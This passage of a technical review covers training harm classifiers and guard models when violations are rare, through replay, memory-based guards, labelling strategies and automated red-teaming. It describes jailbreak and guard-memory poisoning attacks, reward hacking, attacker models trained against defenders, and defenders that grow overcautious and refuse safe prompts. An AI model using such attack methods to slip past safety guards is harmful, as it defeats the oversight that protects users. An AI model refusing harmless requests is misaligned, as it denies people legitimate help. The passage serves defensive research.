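A low margin means the model could easily give the unsafe response. The software replays each example with a probability proportional to e<sup>−*m*/*η*</sup>, where *m* is the margin and *η* controls how strongly it favours low-margin examples. With *η* = 1, an example with a margin of 0 comes up about 20 times as often as one with a margin of 3.

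These priorities go out of date. A model may handle an attack well when the example enters the store but fail on it two updates later. The old margin would still mark the example as easy, so the software would replay it too rarely. Sood and colleagues therefore recalculate the margins of all stored examples before each new kind of attack. For a harm classifier, the equivalent would be to rescore every stored violation, which takes little compute for a store of a few thousand.

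Attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time when the software chose stored examples by priority and 16.3% of the time when it chose them at random. But by the paper's measure of forgetting, random replay also preserved the model's defences against earlier attacks, which were on average 0.3 percentage points stronger at the end than when the model first learned them. The advantage of priorities must therefore have come largely from something other than preventing forgetting, probably extra practice on attacks the model had never learned well.

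Whether replay prevents forgetting can depend on the training method. When Sood and colleagues replaced their reinforcement learning method with direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of responses, the model's defences against earlier attacks fell by 23 points on average. The model had stored examples in both cases, so developers can't assume that storing examples is enough to prevent forgetting.

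Replaying the hardest examples most often also carries a risk for classifiers. A mislabelled example looks hard because a good classifier keeps predicting a different label, so the system would replay labelling mistakes most often too. The Road Runner Blocker improved greatly after its developers corrected wrong labels, and a system that prioritises hard examples would need similar checks on the ones it replays most.

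### Looking up old cases instead of retraining

If retraining causes forgetting, another option is to leave the classifier's weights unchanged and give it records of past cases when it judges a request. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that works this way. Each entry in its memory describes an attack strategy, the conditions under which to block a request, and similar requests that the guard should allow. When a request arrives, the system retrieves the most similar entries, a language model discards those that do not apply, and the guard reads the rest before deciding.

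To test this on attacks that the memory did not cover, the researchers filled it with five kinds of jailbreak and then sent the guard a stream of a sixth, letting it add entries after each decision. Persuasion attacks on a chatbot succeeded 46.6% of the time with the memory frozen and 27.0% by the end of the stream. The guard also refused more harmless requests, 5.4% compared with 2.5%. Eleven of 12 such tests showed a clear overall improvement.

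Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same guard on the cases used to fill the memory. The two approaches made different mistakes on an unfamiliar kind of attack:

| | Attacks missed, on average | Harmless requests refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with growing memory | 12.7% | 3.6–5.4% | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuned guard | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% | 88.9 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks blocked and the share of harmless requests allowed. The comparison favours the guard with the memory, which kept learning from the new attack during the test while the fine-tuned guard did not. With its memory frozen, the first guard scored only 84.8. Lookup therefore seems to be a quicker and more selective way to add cases, but these results don't show that it learns more from the same cases than fine-tuning does.

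The approach could suit a service where violations are rare, because the first seven pairs of examples gave the guard about 20 points of its eventual 33-point gain. But half the requests in the test streams were attacks, so the memory would take much longer to collect examples of a new attack on a service where one request in a thousand is a violation.

It is also slow, taking about 13 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware. Skipping the step that discards irrelevant entries cut this to 2.3 seconds but lowered the average score from 93.4 to 91.7. The memory can also be attacked. When the researchers wrote false entries directly into it, the share of harmless requests the guard refused rose from 10.8% to as much as 32.1%. Giving unchecked entries less weight brought the rate back to 10.8%.

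### Dropping penalties that look finished

Baldo and colleagues used Dynalize, a changing list of penalties, against reward hacking. It does almost the opposite of replay, because it drops a penalty once the habit it targets disappears from the latest batch of responses. This keeps the list short enough for one model to check every response against the whole list at once.

According to the training log, this happened too early in the creative-writing experiment. The system added a penalty for overlong stories at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45. In the counselling experiment, the system never repeated a penalty exactly, but it added three similar ones for unrequested lectures on psychology, at steps 25, 102 and 177. Either the habit kept returning after its penalty had lapsed, or the check for duplicates missed the overlap.

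The published settings make it much easier to drop a penalty than to restore it. If a habit appears independently in one response out of 1,000, there is a 60% chance that a step's batch of 512 responses contains no examples of it, which is enough for the system to drop the penalty. Suppose the habit then grows to one response in 100. The language model that proposes penalties reads only 32 responses every five steps, and the habit must appear in responses to at least two prompts for the model to propose a penalty. The chance of that is about 4% at each check. The habit would probably have to become much more common before the penalty returned.

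There is a simple case for permanently keeping the penalty for a serious violation, because a penalty that the policy never triggers doesn't reduce its reward. The only drawbacks are the extra checking and any responses that the checking model flags by mistake.

### Replay cannot supply new kinds of violation

A store of past failures contains only those that somebody has already recognised. When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on known exploits, the next policy mostly found different ones.

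New attacks often reuse old techniques, however, so stored cases can help against similar attacks. Choi and colleagues filled a guard's memory with examples of one kind of jailbreak and tested the guard on the others. It scored 80.8 on average, compared with 92.8 on the stored kind and about 61 with no memory. Stored cases therefore improved the score on other kinds of attack by about three-fifths as much as on their own kind. The improvement was smaller for some pairs. For example, storing attacks that scramble characters helped less against attacks that use persuasion.

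All of these attacks disguised requests from the same benchmark in different ways. They show how well a memory of past failures helps the classifier recognise a new disguise, which is easier than recognising a new kind of harm.

### Changed rules and sensitive data

Stored labels can also become wrong, and balanced replay strengthens them as much as correct ones. Suppose a company relaxes its rules, and 20 of its 200 stored violations are now acceptable. Those 20 items would hardly matter in random batches, but in half-and-half batches they make up 5% of the training examples, or about 13 in every batch of 256.

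Developers can limit the damage from rule changes by recording which version of the rules each label followed and why the item broke them. After a change, people need to review only the affected items, and a reasoning model could do a first pass using the written rules. Choi and colleagues' memory makes corrections even easier, because its entries are in plain language and developers can delete them one at a time. Deleting an example from an ordinary store doesn't affect a classifier already trained on it until developers retrain the classifier.

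The same difficulty arises when the law or a user requires a company to delete data. Real violations can include threats against named people, private messages and material that is illegal to possess. Acceptable examples may be sensitive too. Baldo and colleagues trained on 10,000 samples from real counselling conversations, which they anonymised and will not publish. A store of successful attacks is also dangerous if it leaks, but keeping it secret makes the defence harder for outsiders to check. Choi and colleagues decided to release their attack data for that reason, while acknowledging that others could misuse it.

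Storing embeddings instead of the original text would reduce some of these risks, but the embeddings go out of date when the model that produced them changes, and nobody can reread them to correct a label.

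## Which real outputs should people label when violations are rare?

Replay can't supply new kinds of violation, so examples of these have to come from fresh outputs, and people can read only a small share of those outputs. Active learning uses the current classifier's scores to choose which outputs people read. It works well for violations the classifier already scores fairly high, but hardly at all for those it scores near zero.

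### OpenAI's three streams

Markov and colleagues described in 2022 how OpenAI chose text for labelling. Their classifier gave each text a separate score for eight categories of harm. They drew a large random batch of real user traffic, masked personal information, scored everything with the latest classifier, and picked items for labelling in three parallel streams:

- The random stream ignored the scores, so part of the training data kept the same mix as real traffic.
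- The high-score stream picked at random among items above a threshold in some category.
- The uncertain stream picked items with scores closest to 0.5, a method known as uncertainty sampling.

They then pooled the picks and reweighted them so that no single source of traffic dominated. A source with 100 times as many items as another got only ten times the weight.

To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 production items, had about 2,000 of those items labelled, and added them to the training set. They ran the procedure once with the three streams and once with random selection alone.

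| Share of labelled items | Random selection | Three streams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
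| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

Over three rounds, about 6,000 labels would yield about 2,400 violations with the three streams and 200 with random selection. The classifier also improved more in every category with the three streams than with random selection.

Even at a ratio of 22, a round of 2,000 labels contains only about 13 hateful threats (0.67%), the rarest category, although a pool of 500,000 items probably held about 150. The researchers didn't test the streams separately, so the results don't show which one found the violations. Their validation set had only about 5,500 production items. At the rates in the random sample, it would have included about two hateful threats and five cases of self-harm, so unless the researchers enriched it, the scores for the rarest categories are based on very few examples.

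### Real labels compared with invented ones

The same study compared real labels with synthetic examples. The researchers measured each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores about the same as the violation rate. All the classifiers below faced the same production traffic:

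| | 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 labelled production items added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The researchers curated the synthetic examples to correct a bias. An earlier version of the classifier had labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful, so they wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling in a group of people made a hateful example, and filling in an object such as a black blanket made a safe one. The synthetic examples improved performance in seven of the eight categories but worsened it for graphic violence. Adding production labels then improved all eight, mostly by much more. Those labels had an advantage because they came from the same traffic as the test, but that is also the traffic the classifier has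 to judge.

The classifier got worse when the researchers generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones and took each label from the prompt that had requested the text. They suspect that noisy labels like these do more harm once a developer already has a large, carefully labelled set.

Unlabelled traffic also improved some scores. In one variant of training, the classifier also processed 100,000 unlabelled production items and learned internal features that made it hard for a second network to tell public text from production text. With the public and synthetic examples, this raised the graphic-violence score from 0.093 to 0.507, higher than the 0.443 that ordinary training reached with 60,000 production labels. But it raised the self-harm score only to 0.296, less than half the score reached with those labels, and lowered the hate score from 0.551 to 0.476.

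### When uncertain items are nearly all safe

Researchers disagree about how well uncertainty sampling works for rare classes. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) gives the usual argument for it, which is that two classes tend to be more evenly mixed near the boundary between them than in the data as a whole, so people label more items from the rare class. *GALAXY* (2022) reports that under extreme imbalance the method picks mostly from the common class and learns slowly.

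Both can be right, because the result depends on what a score of 0.5 means. If the scores are accurate probabilities, half of the items that score 0.5 are violations, so labelling them is worthwhile. But if a developer trained the classifier on a balanced dataset and the real violation rate is 0.1%, the earlier correction for a changed violation rate gives an item that scores 0.5 a 0.1% chance of being a violation, the same as an item picked at random.

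Developers can correct the classifier's scores before choosing which outputs to label, or they can label the highest-scoring outputs, a method that *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) calls adaptive retrieval. This method doesn't need corrected scores, because the correction doesn't change how the outputs rank. However, it selects the most familiar violations, and the classifier learns the least from them.

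### Violations that score near zero

Correcting the scores doesn't help with a violation that the classifier ranks among the safest items. Suppose users start asking for weapons in coded language and the classifier gives these requests a score of 0.01. That score is too low for the high-score stream and too far from 0.5 for the uncertain stream, so nobody labels the requests. The next classifier is trained without them and gives them 0.01 again. *Active Data Discovery* (2022) studies this situation, in which a rare kind of example is absent from the labelled data and the model always misclassifies it.

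In *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019), randomly choosing which items to label, with better odds for uncertain ones, worked about as well as always choosing the most uncertain. It could work better when the first labelled set was badly chosen. For harm classifiers, every item also needs a minimum chance of selection. If the odds depend on uncertainty alone, a request that scores 0.01 will still almost never be selected.

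Another option is to label outputs that resemble known violations, instead of choosing outputs by score. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does this for search advertisements that are offensive only in context, such as a "night out dress" shown to someone looking for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. Google's software links advertisements that have similar images or landing pages, then copies the label "offensive" from known cases to the advertisements linked to them. This finds advertisements that reuse an offensive picture with new wording. People labelled several thousand of the examples found this way to train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast one.

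In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by over 80% at the same false-positive rate. Another Google model judged the results, so the figure doesn't count offensive pairs that model would also accept. The experiment changed the labels, the training data and the classifier's design together, so we can't tell how much the search contributed. The search also has to start from a known violation, so it can find new versions of an old harm but not a harm unlike any already known.

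### Selective labelling

Many services build their next training set from reviewers' decisions on items that the classifier flags or users report, rather than choosing items to label. Statisticians call such data selectively labelled, because an earlier decision determines which items get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, points to a much older version of the problem in medicine. Doctors mainly send patients who look ill for a definitive test, so they don't learn how many of the others were ill, and any estimate of the first examination's accuracy can be wrong.

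An example shows how misleading the labels can be. Suppose a service handles 100,000 outputs, including 80 violations of a familiar kind and 20 of a new kind. The classifier catches 95% of the familiar violations and 5% of the new ones, and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. Users report about one in ten of the violations it misses.

| | Familiar kind | New kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
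| Flagged by the classifier | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Let through | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Let through, then reported by users | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The company knows of 79 violations, and its classifier caught 77 of them, or 97%. There are 100 violations in all, so true recall is 77%. The new kind of violation makes up a fifth of the 100 but only three of the 79 in the next training set. Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech was also a share of known violations.

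User reports may help even less on a chatbot than on a social network, because someone who wanted instructions for a weapon and got them has no reason to report it.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the opposite gap in fraud detection. A bank that blocks a payment never learns whether it was fraudulent, but it eventually finds out about the payments it allows. The hidden errors are therefore false alarms, rather than misses as in content moderation. Google's advertising team faced a related problem. Advertisements that reach users have already passed the existing filters, so training a classifier only on those would leave out the violations the filters catch. Kumar and colleagues therefore took training examples from both the displayed and the rejected advertisements.

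Checking only flagged items is common outside content moderation too. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found selective labels in studies of hiring, policing, credit, financial auditing and other fields. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on the use of AI-written labels in economics, calls checking only flagged records "the common practice" and shows that it overlooks the missed cases that bias the results.

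OpenAI's label audits in 2022 had a milder form of the same weakness. For each category, Markov and colleagues had auditors recheck ten items that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. This used the auditors' time well, since nearly everything in a random sample would have been safe. The second group was meant to reveal violations that annotators had missed, but it couldn't include any that the classifier had scored at 50% or below.

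### What a random sample costs and buys

The only sure way to find violations that score near zero is to label some outputs regardless of their score. In the example above, the classifier flagged 77 violations and 999 false alarms, so reviewers find one violation for every 14 flagged outputs they read. Among the 98,924 outputs that the classifier let through, they would find one for every 4,300. At 30 seconds per output, a reviewer needs about seven minutes to find a flagged violation and 36 hours to find a missed one.

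Labeling the sample gives the company examples it can't get any other way. Most of the missed violations are of the new kind, so once reviewers confirm one, a similarity search like Google's could find many of the others. The sample also gives an unbiased estimate of how much the classifier misses, though a precise estimate takes far more labels than finding a first example.

Developers can label fewer outputs and still get an unbiased estimate of how common violations are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that draws a new sample each day from the content users saw. The system is more likely to select risky and widely seen content, and it corrects for these unequal odds when it calculates the estimate.

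In principle this works by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose that of the 23 missed violations, 13 are among 10,000 outputs with middling scores and ten are among the other 88,924. With 2,000 labels, reviewers could read one in ten of the middling group and about one in 89 of the rest. Each violation they find in the middling group counts as ten, and each one from the rest counts as 89. The estimate is still 23 on average, and reviewers find about 1.4 violations per 2,000 labels instead of the 0.5 they would find by sampling all the outputs at the same rate.

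However, the estimate varies a lot from one sample to the next, because a single violation found among the low-scoring outputs adds 89 to it. The method also requires every output to have some chance of selection. If a company never samples outputs below a certain score, it is labelling selectively again.

### Can a detector label its own traffic?

If human labels are expensive, developers may want the classifier to label new traffic itself. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's human labels. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

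In the self-labelling version, the detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers added those labels to the training set as if they were correct and retrained the detector on the whole set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks the detector missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better.

Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new prompts were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly, and learning from them prepared it for the next small change. The results were much less impressive when the researchers made the task harder or the training cheaper:

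| Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels at the start | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Retraining on only the most uncertain half of new prompts | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| Retraining only a final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the lower three rows, the detector did slightly worse when retrained on its own labels than with no retraining. Those differences may be due to chance, since the researchers ran these versions once and the result with no retraining was uncertain by about two points either way. The difference in results between retraining on its own labels and on human labels is more reliable.

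The prompts a detector is uncertain about are good ones for people to label. The detector makes most of its mistakes on these prompts, so its own labels for them are poor training data. Retraining it on its labels for all the prompts dilutes those mistakes with many easy, correct labels.

Rarity would also make self-labelling more dangerous than this test suggests. About one prompt in six in the test was a jailbreak, so a detector that catches 99.7% of jailbreaks and flags 0.1% of harmless prompts would add about 3,890 real jailbreaks and 20 false ones to its training set. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, a million prompts would add 997 real jailbreaks and 999 false ones, so half of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks in the next training set would be harmless.

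The change was slow partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining 76 templates, sampled according to votes on a website, with different harmful requests. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who tests prompts against it until one gets through would produce the sudden change that self-labelling can't follow.

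Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that weren't in the dataset. It caught 10% of the successful jailbreaks of one kind and 14% of those of the other. If such prompts had arrived in ordinary traffic, self-labelling would have marked most of them as harmless in the next detector's training data.

For such cases the researchers built a monitor that needs no labelled jailbreaks and looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

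1. A harm classifier checks the chatbot's response, and the monitor continues only if the response looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The software puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, into the same surrounding text and sends them to a small chatbot.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

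The monitor caught 51% of the successful prompts of one new kind and 79% of the other. On the main dataset it was less accurate than the self-labelling detector. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed cases to the detector's training set. The monitor relies on an existing harm classifier to recognise harmful responses, so it can reveal a new way of disguising requests only if the classifier recognises the resulting harm.

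### Does reinforcement learning need 100 times fewer labels?

Expert labels are slow to produce as well as expensive. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. The people who write the rules first label a few hundred examples. Training reviewers to match them takes a couple of months, and the reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

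The Meta researchers say reinforcement learning can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce the experts' verdicts. In their method, the model reads the rules and the item, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the expert's, and further rewards for the format, length and quality of the reasoning.

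The factor of 10 has reasonable support. On three real moderation tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. But the researchers chose the small sets in the same way as the test data and describe them, but not the large sets, as high quality. Better-matched labels may therefore explain part of the difference.

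The evidence for the factor of 100 is much weaker. It comes from one task, on which the researchers asked a model for six verdicts on each of 677 examples and kept the 61 on which the verdicts differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. The paper multiplies this roughly 11-fold reduction in examples by the earlier factor of 10. But the two factors come from different language models and different measures of accuracy, and no experiment compared 61 examples with tens of thousands. The researchers also didn't try 61 examples chosen at random, so the benefit of choosing by disagreement is uncertain.

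Training with fewer labels also took more computing power. On the same task, the share of violations caught at 90% precision rose from 0.18 to 0.81 when the researchers increased the number of samples per training step from 128 to 1,024. A developer with little computing power is unlikely to be able to reduce the number of labels as much.

Choosing by disagreement, like uncertainty sampling, can miss examples that the model consistently gets wrong. If the model gives the same wrong verdict six times, there is no disagreement, and the method drops the example. The researchers dropped 76 such examples and argue that they add noise. They write that removing them improved the results, but their figures show that F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86 when they removed only these. *BLM-Guard* (2026), on moderating video advertisements, instead deliberately keeps examples that its model gets wrong every time.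 Some consistent failures will be labelling mistakes and others will be violations that the model can't yet recognise, so getting a second expert opinion on the 76 examples seems better than dropping them all.

Google has reported a similar reduction in labels. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, according to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), a language model first labelled a large pool. Software then found clusters where the model's safe and unsafe labels overlapped, and experts labelled only those cases. Between 250 and 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 from crowdworkers. That is 220 to 400 times fewer labels, well short of the title's 10,000, and the comparison is again between expert labels and cheaper ones.

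All these methods reduce the number of labels needed to learn a violation that is already in the pool and that the classifier is somewhat uncertain about. They don't make it easier to find violations that the classifier scores near zero.

### Classifiers that read the rules

A model that works from written rules doesn't need an example of a new violation if someone has already written a rule against it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, offers ready-made rules that turn gpt-oss-safeguard into a classifier for content unsuitable for teenagers. Examples still help, but a few may be enough. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant cases for a language model to read alongside the item it is classifying. The system can start enforcing against a new pattern within days.

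These models often apply rules wrongly. In OpenAI's hardest test, a model had to judge an item correctly under several sets of rules at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% and the company's internal version scored 52.2%.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested what makes rules hard to apply. They wrote 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke, at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the rules were independent. The middle level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest replaced familiar ideas with invented concepts defined in the rules.

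| Conversations with exactly the right list | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all rules at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all rules at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This standard is severe because a conversation broke about six rules on average, and one mistake made the whole list wrong. A model that only had to say "safe" or "unsafe" would do much better. The most useful result for developers is the improvement in the table's bottom row. Much of the smaller model's trouble came from handling a long document, and it did far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with any related exceptions. Even with simple rules, a common mistake was reacting to a keyword without checking who was speaking, so a chatbot that quoted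 or rejected a forbidden claim was treated as endorsing it.

Judging one rule at a time means running the model once per rule, or about 29 times per conversation at the middle level. Even without this, safety reasoning can take a lot of computing: OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing to it in some recent launches. Two newer designs try to reduce the computing needed. *LPG* (2026) has the model reason only about the rules that seem relevant, and *AdaGuard* (2026) lets it skip the written reasoning when a rule is easy to apply.

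A service could run such a model on only a random sample of outputs, leaving people far fewer items to read. Suppose the model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable items. In a random sample of 10,000 outputs that the ordinary classifier let through, it would flag about 102, including about two real violations. People would then read around 55 items for each missed violation they found, instead of 4,300. Pinterest already has a language model label its daily samples using written rules, and its researchers check the model against a set of trusted labels.

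These savings depend on the rule-reading model detecting violations that the classifier missed. The two may miss the same violations, especially if one supplied the other's training labels. Kumar and colleagues tried to limit this at Google by giving the model that evaluates their classifier a different design from the one that labels its training data, although both are versions of Gemini. People therefore still need to read some of the outputs that both the classifier and the rule-reading model passed, since a violation that both miss would otherwise get a human label only if a user reported it.

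## Can red-teaming supply the violations that the policy no longer produces?

Labeling a service's traffic finds only violations that have already happened. In red-teaming, people or models cause violations on purpose. The Safe RLHF team did this by hand once its model became too safe to produce enough harmful responses, and many researchers now train language models to do it. These models can find failures that ordinary use rarely reveals, but they learn from successful attacks and so gain very little from a system that almost never fails.

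### How a search becomes training data

Researchers call the searcher the attacker and the system under test the defender. A round of red-teaming runs like this:

1. The attacker, a person or a model, writes an input meant to make the defender fail.
2. The defender responds. If it is a guard model, it decides whether to block the input.
3. A judge, also a person or a model, decides whether the result is really a violation.
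4. Developers add the violations that the classifier missed to its training set, along with acceptable examples, and retrain it.
5. The attacker starts again on the new version.

How hard it is to find a classifier's misses depends on whether it screens inputs or outputs. If it screens inputs, an attacker only has to write a harmful input that it passes, however safe the policy is. If it screens outputs, the policy must produce a violation and the classifier must miss it. When the policy produces violations on 1% of attempts and the classifier misses 10% of them, only about one attempt in 1,000 yields a miss. Developers can make these misses easier to find by using a less safe policy to produce the outputs.

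### Human and automated attackers

Early red-teaming used human attackers. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes three rounds in which crowdworkers tried to get offensive messages past a classifier. Each round produced 1,000 examples, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the examples from every round so far plus an older set of toxic Wikipedia comments. The crowdworkers' examples contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms than examples collected the ordinary way, and judging them required more understanding of language.

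*Learning from the Worst* (2020) used expert annotators over four rounds to collect hate speech. Classifiers trained on the data became much better at detecting it, even on tests from outside the project. A German follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), collected 10,996 examples in four rounds. Only 42.4% were hate speech, and thousands of others were acceptable examples meant to fool the classifier. With equal amounts of data, the rounds written by hand helped most, but mixing collection methods gave more consistent gains.

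Human attackers produce varied attacks and can label them carefully, but they are slow. A model can make thousands of attempts for the price of the computing, but it needs training first. In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked an untrained model to rewrite a published set of attacks. Only 0.84% of its versions worked on a language model with no extra safety training, compared with 19.18% of the originals. After three rounds of training, 55.09% worked. At those rates, a developer who wanted 120 failures, the number of catastrophes the Pong Blocker learned from, would need about 14,300 attempts from the untrained attacker or about 220 from the trained one.

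Removing a model's own safety training doesn't make it a good attacker either. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that these models succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 11% to 55% of tests, while models trained to attack succeeded in about 70% to 91%. They also used GPT-4.1 as the judge during training. An automated judge keeps the loop cheap, but its mistakes end up in the labels.

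### The attacker's own shortage

Many of these attackers learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and each attempt earns a reward *r*, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

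If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. The software then sets the advantages to zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with 16 attempts at each of 96 harmful goals. If all attempts have the same independent chance of success, the number of useful groups falls quickly as the defender improves:

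| Attempts that succeed | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Useful groups out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 93 |
| 5% | 56% | 54 |
| 1% | 15% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5 |

A shortage of successful attacks also limits the defender's training. In the same set-up, the attacker trains twice per round, but the defender trains only if at least four successful attacks are available. At a success rate of 0.1%, the round's 3,072 attempts would yield about three successes, so the defender would often get no update.

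*Climbing the Hill* (2026) points out that giving extra weight to rare successes doesn't help when the attacker has had none. Encouraging the attacker to explore also doesn't guarantee that it will succeed within a limited number of attempts.

### Starting with an easier target

One answer is to train the attacker against a weaker defender first. Xu and colleagues similarly started their simulated robots next to obstacles. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker trains on a sequence of models, so that it already succeeds occasionally when it reaches a harder one. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) weakens a model by training it on toxic data to different degrees, then trains the attacker against three of these weakened versions, starting with the weakest.

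In SecTOW, the attacker spends its first training steps on the original model before meeting a version with some safety training. The two then take turns. The attacker looks for failures, the software keeps only attacks that work at least half the time, and the defender trains on them with an equal number of ordinary requests. The defender here is a language model that also reads images, not a separate classifier. Dai, Liu and colleagues measured how often two sets of attacks succeeded and how often the model refused ordinary exam questions:

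| | JailBreakV-28k attacks | MM-SafetyBench attacks | Exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.2% | 67.3% | 0% |
| Brief safety training, SecTOW's starting point | 12.0% | 42.8% | 0.1% |
| Full safety training on fixed examples | 0.6% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| SecTOW, three rounds | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| SecTOW without the easy start | 9.3% | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| SecTOW without the check on attack variety | 9.1% | 37.4% | 10.3% |

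Without the easy start, the defender ended up only slightly safer than brief safety training alone would have made it. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's shortage, because the researchers removed the defender's brief safety training as well as the attacker's practice on the original model. Without that training, the defender may never try refusing, in which case it has a shortage too.

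The other answer is to train the attacker by itself before the defender starts to learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker to succeed with a single message, then trained it in alternation with a defender. They also rewarded the attacker for staying on its assigned goal, which gave it some feedback even when every attack failed. They ran the experiment three times with the prepared attacker and three times with an untrained one:

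| Average of three runs (standard deviation) | Prepared attacker | Untrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 4.9% (1.2) | 7.1% (1.5) |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 21.8% (5.4) | 32.1% (16.9) |
| DAN attacks that succeeded | 22.9% (5.8) | 29.4% (6.0) |
| WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | 1.9% (0.6) | 3.1% (2.2) |
| Safe look-alikes answered (XSTest) | 95.6% (1.8) | 96.9% (1.0) |

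Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that when both models start untrained, the defender gets ahead because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. On average, the defender did better on all four sets of attacks when it faced an attacker prepared in advance. But the runs varied so much that the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than the average.

A stronger attacker can also make the defender too cautious. Doubling the size of a 7-billion-parameter attacker cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender then answered only 88.8% of that benchmark's safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 95.6% with the smaller attacker and 99.2% for the original model. The drop on XSTest was only two points, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed most of the added caution.

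Training an attacker on an easy target is useful only if what it learns also works on other targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker, trained on GPT-4.1, succeeded in 82% to 93% of tests on three smaller models it had not encountered before. However, *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes automated red-teaming at OpenAI, reports that attacks found against one defender do not always work well on others. Developers therefore still need to finish the search for attacks on the system they want to protect.

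### WARD's two loops

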